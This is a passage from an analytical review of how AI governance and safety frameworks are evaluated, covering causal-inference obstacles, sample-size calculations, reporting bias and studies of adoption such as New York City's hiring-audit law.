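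In the worked example, which names no real system, three scores of 82, 88 and 79 give a final score of 83.2 and permission to release. Amin and colleagues don't report that any team has used SAGE-X or that it has ever stopped an unsafe model, yet they write that it turns corporate intentions into "guaranteed sociotechnical outcomes". Their limitations section mentions the choice of weights, the limits of adversarial testing and the burden on small companies, but not the lack of empirical validation. They leave it to other researchers to compare incidents and harm with and without such release gates.

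Even a small pilot would probably have improved the framework. One table sets the pass mark for justification at 80 and another sets it at 75, so a model that scores 77 fails under the first and passes under the second. The maturity scale classes organisations that score between 61 and 85 as certified, although a model needs 80 for release. A team applying the rules to a single model could have found these contradictions in an afternoon.

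The review itself also warrants caution. The database search returned 4,286 records according to its text, but its table of the same search adds up to 589. It gives two different accounts of why it excluded 388 papers, one based on their type and the other on their quality. It also makes a claim about the correlation between governance paperwork and safety outcomes without providing a coefficient or any data. Its finding that validation is rare agrees with better-documented reviews but adds little to them.

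Researchers who criticise untested frameworks fairly often propose new ones. Alami and colleagues did so after reviewing governance in health care. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend their own matrix of job roles and development stages as a blueprint for companies, and ask other researchers to explore whether a related planning chart is useful. Berman and colleagues address the problem they identified more directly, because the framework they call for would help people evaluate tools. These proposals fit the incentive explanation, but they could equally come from a wish to be constructive.

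### Untested claims elsewhere in computing

Computer scientists were publishing untested claims long before AI safety frameworks became common. *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science* (Tichy, Lukowicz and colleagues, 1995) examined 400 research articles. These came from complete volumes of several journals, a conference, and a random sample of 50 titles published in 1993 by the ACM, a large professional society for computing. In the random sample, 40 per cent of the papers that needed experimental validation had none. The figure was about 50 per cent in journals related to software engineering and about 15 per cent in *Optical Engineering*, a journal from another field used for comparison.

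The 40 per cent figure is only a rough estimate, since it comes from at most 50 papers, all more than thirty years old. Tichy and colleagues also counted ordinary technical experiments, such as measuring a program's speed, which are much easier than finding out whether a framework changes a company. But a later survey by Zelkowitz and Wallace also found that 40 to 50 per cent of software engineering papers lacked validation, and that the shares were much smaller in physics, psychology and anthropology. Academics in those fields need publications too, so something else must explain the difference, such as what reviewers expect.

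Machine learning had similar problems. *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1994) examined 113 articles from 1993 and 1994. A third of them did not try their algorithm on even one realistic problem, and a third did not compare it numerically with an existing algorithm. Only 6 per cent gave results for more than one problem with real-world data.

Today, a machine-learning paper that proposes an algorithm without comparing it with others would struggle to get past reviewers. Researchers still build careers on novelty, but shared datasets have made comparisons easy, and reviewers now expect them. Framework builders have no equivalent datasets, so someone with a new audit checklist can't download data on a standard set of companies and measure how well the checklist works on them.

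### Youth, early ideas and the example of medicine

The field's youth may explain only part of the lack of testing. Most responsible-AI tools are less than ten years old, and the first frontier safety frameworks date from 2023. A trial that follows products from design to release can take years, so some evidence may be on its way. But if youth were the main cause, the older tools should by now have better evidence than the newer ones. Datasheets date from 2018, and the studies of dataset misuse still don't test whether datasheets reduce it. Computer science was also about half a century old when Tichy and colleagues found so many unvalidated papers.

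Another defence is that ideas are valuable before anyone tests them. Greenberg and Buxton argue that an early sketch of a design doesn't need the same evaluation as a working prototype. Berman et al. and Kuehnert et al. both accept that a narrow focus on evaluation could suppress innovation. If every proposal needed a field trial first, only large companies could afford to propose frameworks, and some good ideas would never appear.

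This defence works when authors present a proposal as a sketch, but it is much weaker when they set pass marks and tell companies to base release decisions on them, as Amin and colleagues do. Authors can also make an early idea easier to test, with almost no extra work, by stating what result would show it had failed.

Medicine is the hardest case for an explanation based on careers. Medical researchers also need publications and can be disappointed by null results, yet they routinely test treatments. An obvious difference is that the law generally bars companies from selling a new drug without trials showing that it works. Amin and colleagues describe similar demands on medical software, including prospective validation at several centres, and contrast them with the few mandatory tests for commercial frontier models.

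Drugs are also easier to test. A pill stays the same throughout a trial, while a software tool and the work of the people using it may change every month. Such changes make a trial harder to run and interpret, but they don't rule one out. Berman and colleagues point out that schools change too. Education researchers still run evaluations even though pupils switch classes, teachers go on strike and governments rewrite policy. Medical researchers also have guidance for testing complicated interventions, such as changes to how a hospital works.

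Health care has a long tradition of trials, yet few of the health care AI governance frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed offer evidence of their own effects. A hospital can adopt a governance framework without such evidence, while a drug company needs trial results before it can sell a drug. The frameworks are also harder to test than most drugs, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a tradition of testing isn't enough to get frameworks tested when nobody requires it.

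## Why a framework's effect on harm is hard to measure

A framework's effect on harm is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe both, so an evaluator has to estimate one of them from other organisations or other years. This would be hard even if companies cooperated and journals rewarded the work, because companies that adopt frameworks differ from those that don't, serious incidents are rare, and the number recorded depends on how hard people look. Good study designs can overcome these problems for common harms, such as unfair loan decisions, but not for catastrophes, because a study would need dozens of them to count.

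### The missing comparison

Statisticians define an effect by comparing two *potential outcomes*. For a given company, let Y(1) be the number of harmful incidents next year if it adopts the framework, and Y(0) the number if it doesn't. The average effect across a group of companies is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average. If a company would have four incidents without the framework and three with it, the effect on that company is −1, and a negative average means that the framework reduces harm.

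A company either adopts a framework or doesn't, so an evaluator can observe how much harm occurs in a given period with the framework or without it, but not both. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, calls this the fundamental problem facing causal inference. The company's record from the year before is a poor substitute for the unobserved outcome, because its products, staff and users were different then.

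Comparing adopters with other companies introduces self-selection, since careful companies may be more likely to adopt. The gap between the groups then has two parts:

observed gap = effect on adopters + gap that would have existed anyway.

Suppose adopters would have averaged two incidents a year without the framework, while other companies average five. If the framework has no effect, adopters still have three fewer incidents than the others. If it causes one extra incident a year at each adopter, they still have two fewer, so comparing the two groups would make a harmful framework look helpful.

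A real example is OHSAS 18001, a former international standard for managing health and safety at work. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. Three years after certification, the certified workplaces had a 15 per cent lower risk of severe accidents. But their risk had already been 14 per cent lower two years before certification, so certification seems to have made almost no difference.

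The researchers give two possible reasons for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to seek certification, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for it, in which case the standard did help. AI companies could create the same ambiguity by following much of a framework before they announce it.

Selection can also make a framework look worse than it is, if companies adopt it because their products are dangerous. If they adopt it just after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever they do, so a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the framework's benefit.

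### Changes during the study

Companies often change several things at once, so one that adopts a framework may also hire safety staff, replace its model and respond to a new law. For example, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's published figures to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimate falls from about 60 per cent in the first seven months of 2025 to 8 per cent in the last three, after OpenAI introduced and then updated GPT-5. If OpenAI had also adopted a new framework in August 2025, a before-and-after study would have attributed the whole improvement to the framework, even if the new model was safer for other reasons.

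Spillover between companies is another problem. The usual comparison assumes that one company's adoption doesn't affect harm at another, but frameworks are public documents and engineers change jobs. If the comparison companies copy the useful parts, the framework will appear to reduce harm less than it does.

Spillover can also make a framework look more effective than it is. Suppose two chatbot companies each have ten incidents of fraud a year. One adopts a framework and bans some of its fraudsters, who move to the other company and commit three frauds there instead. The adopter now has seven incidents and its competitor has 13. If we compare the two companies, the framework seems to have prevented six incidents, but the total is still 20.

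*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how access to AI affects people's performance, lists related threats within a single organisation, such as participants in the control group using AI without permission. Similarly, in a trial of a safety checklist, a team assigned to work without one could ask a chatbot to write one.

The same guidelines recommend using one version of the model throughout the study. That is reasonable for an afternoon's task in a laboratory, but few companies would freeze a product or a framework for a year. An evaluator can instead define the treatment as following whichever version is current. This answers a question that a regulator might well ask, but it would not show which version worked.

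### How many organisations a study needs

Suppose that 2 per cent of organisations have a serious AI incident each year and that a framework would halve the rate. An evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, known as 80 per cent power, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level. The number of organisations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

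where p₁ is the rate without the framework and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, n is about 2,300.

| Yearly share of organisations with an incident | Organisations per group | Expected incidents in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| falls from 20% to 10% | about 200 | about 60 |
| falls from 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | about 70 |
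| falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 | about 70 |

The last column shows why rare incidents are hard to study. An evaluator needs about 60 or 70 incidents to detect a halving, whatever the rate, so rarer incidents require more organisations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the 2,300 to about 3,900 and the 47,000 to about 80,000.

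Frontier safety frameworks have far fewer potential subjects than that. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. Even a trial that randomly gave frameworks to six of 12 companies could be inconclusive. If four of the six companies without a framework had a disaster and none of the others did, an exact statistical test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

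A record with no serious incidents is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Twelve companies would accumulate 30 developer-years in two and a half years. If a developer has a probability p of a serious incident each year, and the years are independent, the chance of no incidents in 30 developer-years is (1 − p)³⁰, which is still 5 per cent when p is 9.5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate would therefore be nearly 10 per cent even if none of the 12 companies had an incident.

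Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. By the same rule, showing that a developer's yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 developer-years without an incident, or 250 years for twelve companies.

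Early plans for testing self-driving cars faced the same statistical problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. An evaluator of AI safety frameworks can't add frontier developers the way a car company can add cars to its fleet.

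### How better detection can hide success

Evaluators count recorded incidents, which are only some of the incidents that happen. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded.

A good framework should reduce harm per use. But under many frameworks, companies also monitor their systems and report what goes wrong, which increases the share of incidents recorded. Suppose that true incidents fall from ten to seven after a company adopts a framework, while the share recorded rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The recorded count then rises by 40 per cent, from 3 to 4.2, even though harm has fallen by 30 per cent.

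Hospitals have this problem too. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which better audits were associated with higher recorded infection rates. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* reviewed studies that searched patients' records for signs of harm. Studies found an average of 38.7 harmful events per 100 admissions when the reviewers had few concerns about how the method was applied, and 10.7 when its application was unclear. The studies covered different hospitals, so real differences in care may explain some of the gap, but a threefold difference would hide the effect of most safety programmes.

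Public records of AI incidents are less systematic than hospital records. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on English-language press reports, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial cases. One prolific contributor to the database described looking for more reports on an incident until new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, predicts that public attention will increase reporting at first, but that coverage of individual incidents will fall as AI becomes routine. Companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because they depend on how much each company spends on detection.

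A single disclosure can greatly change the number of recorded harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries covered two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each summarised many cases. One of these drew on OpenAI's disclosure of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company that had disclosed nothing would have looked safer.

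The researchers then estimated use and harm separately for the United States. Conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore increased while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Estimating use and harm separately is a much better way to read the trend than counting news stories, but these estimates apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot. The researchers' own uncertainty model also gave only 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. Without a comparison group, the estimates can't establish that any framework caused the fall.

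New laws may not improve the public data much. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York had adopted AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. The EU rules don't require authorities to combine the reports or publish them. The two state laws cover only a few frontier developers and the most severe incidents, and neither requires public disclosure.

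An evaluator can reduce reporting bias by measuring harm independently of the framework. For instance, the same outside team could inspect a random sample of decisions at every company, including those that had not adopted the framework. If the inspections began well before adoption, any initial jump in recorded harm would be over by the time the framework was adopted.

### Proxy measures and delayed outcomes

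Because harm is rare and poorly recorded, evaluators often measure something easier that they expect to correlate with it. Such *proxy measures* include the gap in a lending model's error rates between two groups and the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. A proxy's *construct validity* is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Few proxies for AI harm have a demonstrated link to it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. Most measured the model or its output. The researchers found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component to harm users later experienced. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, an evaluator may not know whether an improvement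 in score from 0.6 to 0.7 has made anyone safer.

Serious harm can also come from parts of a system that model tests leave out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Harm appeared alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment more often than alongside defects in the model. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. No one was required to check the alert before the police responded. A framework that added such a check could have prevented the harm without changing the detector's accuracy, so a study that used accuracy as a proxy for harm would have found no effect.

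The two coders' agreement on how to classify the type of failure was only 0.67 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the researchers treat those classifications as provisional. Press reports may also overrepresent misuse, since technical faults can go unnoticed.

A proxy becomes less trustworthy when the framework rewards improving it. A common rule of thumb for fairness is that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most advantaged group. A lender could meet that target by approving loans that people can't repay, which would improve the proxy but leave the borrowers worse off.

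Harm may also take a long time to appear. A bank can take weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and a hospital can take years to learn that a prediction was wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period and tests whether proxies can stand in for the missing outcomes. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. The monitoring system detected every change to what the transactions looked like, but missed the changes that affected only which ones were fraudulent. No monitor could detect these from the transactions alone, and real fraudsters have a strong incentive to produce them.

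Researchers testing a framework must choose between measuring an early proxy for harm and waiting for the real outcomes. The proxy may miss the harm that matters, but by the time the real outcomes arrive, the company may have replaced the product and rewritten the framework.

### Randomised and staggered rollouts

Random assignment is the best remedy for self-selection. If a large company gives a checklist to a random half of its product teams, the two halves should be about equally careful, and also similar in ways that nobody measured.

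If 20 per cent of products would normally ship with a serious fault and the checklist halved that, such a trial would need about 200 teams in each group. Only a very large company or a consortium could provide that many.

If teams share ideas, the evaluator may have to assign whole companies or departments together, which takes a larger sample because teams in the same group tend to have similar results. With ten teams in each department and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, so the trial would need about 750 teams instead of 400.

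Randomisation doesn't guarantee a good study. Rubin gives the example of a medical trial in which 90 per cent of patients ignore their assignment and many drop out. A careful study without random assignment could well be more reliable. Similarly, if most teams in the checklist trial never open the checklist, the trial can show the effect of issuing it but little about the effect of using it.

In a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the framework, starting at a randomly chosen time. Each month the evaluator compares teams that have it with teams that are still waiting, so a new law or model that affects everyone doesn't distort the result. This suits a company that has already decided to adopt a framework but can't train everyone at once. The evaluator has to measure outcomes in the same way throughout and leave enough time between start dates for the framework to take effect. The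 teams that go last may pick up the new practices before their turn.

### Comparisons without random assignment

A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change among adopters with the change among similar organisations that didn't adopt. If adopters fall from 10 incidents to 6 while the others fall from 12 to 10, the estimated effect is −4 − (−2), or −2 incidents. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the framework. To make that assumption credible, the evaluator needs several years of earlier data and a good explanation of why the adopters adopted the framework when they did.

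Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used this method and matching to study OHSAS 18001 in the United States. They too found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. But they also estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, whereas Dyreborg and colleagues found no further fall in Denmark. Both results could be right, because the countries, years and accident records differed. Evaluators of AI frameworks would lack the long official injury records these studies relied on, and could expect at least as much disagreement.

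Berman and colleagues mention several other methods for cases where random assignment is impossible. One is *regression discontinuity*, which would suit a law that requires a framework only from companies above a certain size. Companies just above and just below the threshold should be similar in other ways, so a sudden difference in harm there would suggest that the requirement had an effect. The method needs many companies close to the threshold, and they must not be able to choose which side they fall on.

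An *encouragement design* randomises an incentive to adopt the framework and leaves the decision to each company. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as the experimental counterpart of instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't randomise the treatment itself. For example, a regulator could offer free help with adoption to a random half of companies. If 60 per cent of the companies offered help adopt the framework, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, the offer raises adoption by 40 percentage points. If all the companies offered help average 0.92 incidents, compared with 1.00 for the rest, the offer prevents 0.08 incidents per company. Dividing 0.08 by 0.40 gives an average of 0.2 fewer incidents for each company that adopted because of the offer.

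That calculation is valid only if the offer affects harm solely through adoption and doesn't discourage any company from adopting the framework. If the regulator's consultants also fix faults during their visits, the estimate of the framework's effect will wrongly include the effect of those repairs. Because the offer changes the behaviour of only 40 per cent of companies, the study also needs about six times as many companies as a trial in which every company complied.

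### Seeded-fault tests

In a seeded-fault test, the evaluator puts known defects into a system and checks whether people who follow the framework find them. Solozobov's experiment tested a monitoring system this way. An evaluator of an audit scheme could give auditors a lending model with a hidden bias, and an evaluator of a frontier framework could use a model trained to conceal a dangerous ability.

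Planting faults lets an evaluator test a framework without waiting for a rare event. Suppose ordinary reviewers find 40 per cent of the planted faults and reviewers using the framework find 70 per cent. A trial could detect that difference with about 40 faults per group, if different reviewers examined them. The evaluator also knows how many faults there were, so better detection can't be mistaken for greater harm.

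The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the reviewers must not know where they are. Researchers should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything will find every fault. Even if the reviewers do well, the company might not act on what they find, and the faults that eventually hurt people might be ones that nobody thought to plant.

### Common harms and catastrophes

Trials can measure harm directly when the harm is frequent, happens soon after the decision and affects many separate organisations. Wrongly rejected job applications, unfair loan refusals and bad medical advice could all qualify, but researchers would have to agree on how to recognise each one.

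A huge number of users can make a study look larger than it is. If one company adopts a framework and millions of conversations with its chatbot become safer, the study measures the change in that chatbot precisely but still covers only one company. Anything else the company changed that year could explain the improvement. To learn about the framework, an evaluator needs many companies or teams that adopted it independently.

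Outcome data cannot establish whether a framework reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a framework cuts a developer's yearly risk of causing one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of 30 developer-years without a catastrophe would be 74 per cent if the framework worked and 55 per cent if it did nothing, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that it worked. A catastrophe in the first year wouldn't prove that the framework had failed, because a 1 per cent risk would remain even if it worked. Detecting the improvement reliably would take about 70 catastrophes, which is presumably far more than society would tolerate.

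Frontier frameworks are even harder to check against outcomes because most don't state what level of risk they are meant to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Even if someone could measure a developer's yearly risk exactly, they would usually have no stated target to compare it with.

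Evaluators can still test the steps meant to prevent a catastrophe by deliberately introducing faults. They can also count near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes. But near misses are a proxy for catastrophic risk, and companies that look harder will find more of them. A framework could also halve the number of minor incidents and leave the risk of a catastrophe unchanged, if the two have different causes.

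## What adoption studies show

There is fairly good evidence that companies know more about responsible AI than they did in 2019, and that more of them have specialist staff, written policies and tools for it. There is much less evidence that the policies and tools have changed companies' products, and adoption studies don't measure whether fewer people get hurt.

People use "adoption" to mean anything from having heard of a framework to changing how they work because of it. An engineer may have heard of a fairness checklist that her company never made official policy, and teams may ignore a checklist that is official policy. Interviews and surveys can measure awareness well and official adoption adequately, but they are weaker evidence that teams follow a framework and weaker still that it has changed their work.

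### Awareness, roles and tools

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies is the best source on awareness and formal adoption. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until researchers asked about them. In later studies, participants could more often explain why fairness and explainability mattered, even if they had no special responsibility for them.

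Many of these comparisons involve different groups of people. For example, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in one from 2019, but the surveys differed in design and sample. A study by Vaast is more convincing because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

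Companies have also made the work more formal. In the early studies, it depended on individual advocates, and some fairness checks began as chats between colleagues. Since 2023, researchers have found dedicated job titles, oversight committees and regular procedures for fairness testing. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

Tool use has grown too. Many participants in early studies had never heard of a fairness toolkit until the researchers showed them one, but many in recent studies already used them at work. Regulation seems to have encouraged some of this. European practitioners often said they had learned about responsible AI through the EU's data protection law, and some companies wrote policies and hired staff to prepare for AI rules that nobody was enforcing yet.

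Many people who do this work have little training for it. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including people whose job is responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because other details can reveal a person's sex. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. A survey of tool use would count both groups as adopters.

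More than 120 papers also mention weak support from employers. Responsible-AI teams are often understaffed and have to fit their tests into a product team's schedule, so some can do only a superficial check before launch. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to spare the time. More than 100 papers mention poor fit with daily work. Many frameworks are too abstract to guide an engineer's decisions, and many tools examine a finished model's output but offer little help with choosing the problem or preparing the data.

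These counts show that the problems are widespread, but they don't measure the share of companies affected. A paper based on 27 interviews might mention poor training because five people brought it up. The research also covers some technologies and places much better than others. Most papers studied older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia.

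### The limits of self-reports

Employees can usually tell a researcher whether their company has a fairness checklist, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it reduces harm, because the harm tends to happen later and to people they never meet. An engineer at a bank, for example, doesn't see the family that the lending model wrongly turned down. She also can't observe what her team would have built without the checklist, although she may have a sensible guess.

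Employees also have reasons to slant their answers. A manager may want the company to look responsible, while an ethics specialist who needs a bigger budget may stress how much remains undone. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

Changes in who takes part in a study can create a false trend. Suppose that 40 per cent of ordinary engineers and all ethics specialists know about a framework. If specialists make up 10 per cent of the people a researcher interviews, measured awareness is 46 per cent. If companies then hire more specialists and they make up half of the next sample, measured awareness rises to 70 per cent, even if awareness among ordinary engineers is still 40 per cent.

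### New York City's hiring law

Researchers can check compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 without relying entirely on what employers say about themselves. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for differences by race and sex. They must also post the results online and tell candidates about the tools.

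In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audit reports. In all, 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

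A missing audit is not necessarily a violation, so it doesn't follow that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have concluded, perhaps correctly, that the law didn't cover the one it used, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Less innocently, it might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have obtained an audit and kept it private. A missing notice could also be lawful, since employers may send notices to candidates by email or post.

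Much of the uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool. The tool must replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it, for instance by producing a score that counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only one will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

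Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Assuming the law covered all 14, the compliance rate would be 70 per cent if it covered 20 of the 267 employers and 10 per cent if it covered 140. Even that assumption is doubtful, because at least one employer in the study posted an audit while denying that its tool fell under the law.

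The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An audit reports *impact ratios*, which compare groups' selection rates. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below the 80 per cent rule of thumb. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 80 per cent. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a candidate could use a low one as evidence in a lawsuit. An employer with a bad result may therefore decide that breaking the city's rule is less risky than publishing the audit.

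More audits have appeared since. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues set out to analyse every audit published under the law, and by early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. The increase could reflect better compliance, wider use of the tools or both.

The city's enforcement records were no better as a measure of compliance. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary for clients, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test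 calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore little evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law did change what some employers do. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. A count of posted audits misses this effect, because an employer that abandons its tool has no audit to post.

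Abandoning the tool would have reduced discrimination only if the recruiters who took over were less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' bias. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced employment discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### The NIST framework's record

No such law compels companies to use NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, so there is even less public evidence about who follows it. NIST left the evaluation of its framework to future work. Three years later, Simons and Broniatowski cited no evaluation by NIST, although one would have been directly relevant to their paper. Their evidence that organisations know about the framework but do not adopt it came from Kolo's 2025 study of mid-sized companies. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which practitioners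 had built frameworks such as NIST's into their companies' procedures. These studies are evidence that companies formally adopted the frameworks, and perhaps complied with them, but not that their systems became safer.

The stress test by Simons and Broniatowski, in which a language model played four roles at a lending company, suggests where the framework might fail. The company used a conventional AI model to score the risk of each loan and an assistant built on a large language model to help staff assess applications. Answers about the two systems earned full credit for governance value at similar rates, 27 of 60 for the scoring model and 30 of 60 for the assistant. But 17 of the answers about the scoring model showed a plausible way to reduce risk, compared with five of those about the assistant.

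A plausible explanation is that managers can control a scoring model through its thresholds and test results, whereas the risk from an assistant depends more on how people use it. For example, underwriters may gradually come to rely on its summaries even if the software doesn't change. In the test's scenarios about this kind of drift, none of the 20 answers about the assistant earned full credit for reducing risk.

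The result is useful for deciding what to study next. A bank could apply the framework to both kinds of system and record which risks its managers correct. The simulation can't predict what the bank would find, because it involved no real managers, budgets or office politics. The 120 answers also came from only 24 scenarios, each run five times, so they aren't equivalent to a sample of 120 companies. The scoring rules favoured answers that reached someone with the power to act, which explains at least part of the senior roles' advantage.

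### Do ethics staff change products?

Interviews with people who work on AI ethics inside companies are better evidence about real organisations. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 of them, from eight technology companies, between February and July 2023. At the more established teams, staff had built ethics reviews into the release process and added fairness measurements to the company's standard testing software. In some of these reviews, product teams had to make essential changes before a release, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked.

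Staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts a product team's work, but fixing it can delay a launch or mean removing a feature. One scientist, called in three months before a major launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so it would have scored highly in a survey of formal adoption.

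The staff had the most success when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a looming scandal. Other concerns seldom got priority. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest working version of a product.

The interviews reveal little about the most important step, which is how product teams reached their final decisions. Ethics staff often said they knew little about this, and the researchers did not interview the product teams. The study also describes conditions in 2023, when several participants lost their jobs in layoffs. Ethics teams may have gained influence since then as new laws took effect, or lost it as competition between AI companies increased.

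A more recent study, *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), followed a start-up that makes AI software for industrial training and had about ten people in development and related roles. The company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that standard doesn't specify what each product must do. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes going through 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. They wrote down what they already did about each one, proposed actions, and rated the actions by impact and effort. The researchers then followed the work for eight weeks.

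The law requires automatic logs, and the team installed monitoring software that records each step the AI takes. An engineer said that they could now trace errors that customers had previously struggled to describe. But the developers had already planned to install the software for debugging, so the requirement probably didn't cause the installation, though it may have sped it up.

Another requirement was to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. The team checked its product, found that it already did this, and wrote that down, so the company complied without changing anything for users.

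The developers were least interested in technical documentation and formal risk management, the requirements that would have added the most new work. They rated both as high in effort and low in impact, and saw them mainly as paperwork for auditors. The resulting action plan included explaining the company's risk-management system to the team, which suggests that the developers were unfamiliar with the system even though it was certified.

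The developers at this company worked most willingly on the rules that least changed what they would have done anyway. This seriously weakens the case for treating enthusiastic adoption as a sign of effectiveness. But the developers' ratings don't show that the unpopular requirements are useless. Outsiders may need documentation to find faults the developers missed, and the developers are not the best judges of that need.

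The study covers one small company that had volunteered to prepare for rules that didn't yet apply to its products. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so the participants gave their opinions of governance to the colleague responsible for it. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took independent notes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But an outsider probably wouldn't have seen the list of tasks or learned that the monitoring software was already planned.

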